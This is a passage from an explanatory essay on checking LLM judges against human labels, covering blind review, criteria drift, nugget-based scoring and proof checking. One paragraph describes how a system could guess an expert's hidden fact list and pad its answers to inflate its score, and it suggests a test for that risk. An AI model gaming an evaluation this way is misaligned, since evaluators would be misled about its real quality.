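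A judge's claim that the human labels missed something therefore needs a test that could show the claim is wrong. The blind review of disagreements described earlier can be that test if the evaluator sets two more rules in advance. First, the judge must point to evidence for each disputed mark, such as the page with the correct dose. Second, the evaluator must report what share of the judge's claims the reviewer confirmed, count rejected claims as false alarms, and list unclear ones separately.

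This check can be quick because the reviewer needs only a random sample of each judge's marks. Judge D would fail on the first mark checked. If the reviewer confirms all 20 marks sampled from judge A's 80, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least about 86% of the 80 are real flaws.

Soboroff suggests using a model to follow the assessor's work and look for mistakes. He warns against simply asking the assessor whether she meant a different label, because people tend to trust computers too much. A blind review reduces that risk.

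The test works poorly for a property like condescension, because there is no page to point to. The developer can ask more people, preferably those who will receive such replies, but if most of them see nothing condescending, she can't reasonably insist that they missed it.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even the people who decide what counts as a flaw may not know their own criteria until they see the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs and build automatic checks from their grades. In the standard task, the model had to find up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

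Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of the participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards **criteria drift**.

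When an annotator's criteria drift, she can appear to have missed flaws in her earlier labels. Suppose she passes ten summaries that don't mention a mild allergy, then reads about a patient for whom such an allergy matters, and marks every missing allergy from then on. A judge that follows her final criteria also marks the first ten summaries, so she appears to have overlooked ten flaws when she had applied a different rule. The evaluator can check for this by asking her to regrade the early summaries without seeing her old labels. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme and go back over earlier assignments.

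One person has given two different labels to the same summary, which is a problem for the view that human labels define the property. Her later label is usually the better standard because she has thought about more cases by then, but an annotator may also become tired and careless.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, much as courts refine the law with new cases. Their study is weak evidence for this, because participants had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task, and most people would still be learning what to look for in that time.

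### Letting people choose the facts

The proposal in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* leaves the criteria to people and gives the repetitive comparison to a judge. It uses **nuggets**, single facts that are as small as possible while still being relevant on their own. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces the method to TREC's question-answering evaluation of 2003. For medical summaries, it could work like this:

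1. **An expert lists the facts.** She reads the record before she sees any automated grades, and writes down what a good summary must contain. Her list might include the dose of a drug, a rise in creatinine, a penicillin allergy and the date of the next appointment. She can also write each fact as a question with an answer, the format used in *DoGMaTiQ* (2026).
2. **The judge looks for each fact.** It compares every summary with the list and records which facts are there, whatever the wording.
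3. **The evaluator calculates the score.** This is the share of listed facts that the summary contains. A summary that leaves out only the allergy scores 3/4, or 75%.
4. **The expert checks and revises.** She reads a sample of the judge's matches. If the summaries remind her of an important fact, she adds it to the list, and the judge checks every summary again.

Assessors used to match facts to reports by hand, and *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) attributes the method's slow adoption to the work this took. In TREC's 2025 evaluation of multilingual reports, people matched the facts in short reports and a program matched them in long ones, but people chose the facts for both (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). A fact counted only if the report's citation supported it.

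The method makes human omissions less harmful to comparisons between systems. If the expert overlooks the creatinine value, it's missing from the list for every system, fluent or clumsy. This prevents the reversal in the earlier example, as long as the expert writes her list before she reads any outputs. A system that reports the creatinine value still gets no credit for it, so the ceiling Soboroff describes remains. Criteria drift is also easier to handle, because the expert changes the list once instead of relabelling every summary.

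But the score measures only missing facts, so a summary with all four facts and ten invented ones could still score 100%. RAGTIME therefore measured separately whether citations supported the sentences. An expert's mistake also affects every comparison, and the results in *No Free Labels* suggest that a wrong reference can be worse than none.

Another weakness is that a model may be able to guess the list. Dietz and colleagues call such lists "predictable secrets". A system that guesses the expert's facts can include them all in its answer and inflate its score. Letting a model propose the facts makes this more likely, and may also anchor the expert to the model's choices. Dietz and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by having a model guess the list, then scoring the systems with the guessed facts. If the ranking hardly changes, the human list offers little protection against guessing.

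*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* gives good reasons for this division of labour but no measurements of how well it works. Upadhyay and colleagues found no obvious benefit from two other combinations of people and models. In both, UMBRELA first removed the passages it labelled irrelevant, and in one the assessors also saw its grades. Neither let people set the criteria for each query, so their result is only weak evidence against nuggets.

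### Questions that more evidence can settle

Better data could resolve some of these disputes, while others require a decision about whose view counts.

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| **Is the dose in this summary wrong?** | The patient's record |
| **Does UMBRELA rank the best search systems as well as a second assessor would?** | A second person's grades for the same queries |
| **Did the annotators miss the flaws that only the judge marked?** | A blind review of a random sample |
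| **Is this passage relevant to a query?** | The person who wrote the query |
| **Is a missing childhood illness serious enough to count as a flaw?** | A decision by the doctors who will use the summaries |

A single label can combine both kinds of question. The record shows whether the patient had the illness, but not whether the summary needed to mention it. An evaluator who asks the two questions separately will have fewer disputes in which one person argues about the facts and another about the standard.

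Mathematics also has both kinds of question, and sometimes few people can check the facts. Suppose a model writes hundreds of manuscripts, and only some include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof is valid or invalid whatever mathematicians think of it, so their labels aren't the final standard. A computer checks the reasoning in a Lean proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. For results without a Lean proof, a mathematician who finds no error after a day's reading may have missed one. An automated judge may miss it too, especially if it couldn't have proved the theorem itself. The evidence for that last point comes from finance questions, which are only a rough guide to research mathematics.

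A judge is more useful here for finding errors than for certifying that there are none. A mathematician can concentrate on a step the judge reports as wrong, but she would have to check the whole proof to confirm a report of no errors. The evaluator can measure how often the judge misses errors by planting some in proofs known to be correct. Whether a correct theorem is interesting is a separate question for mathematicians to decide.
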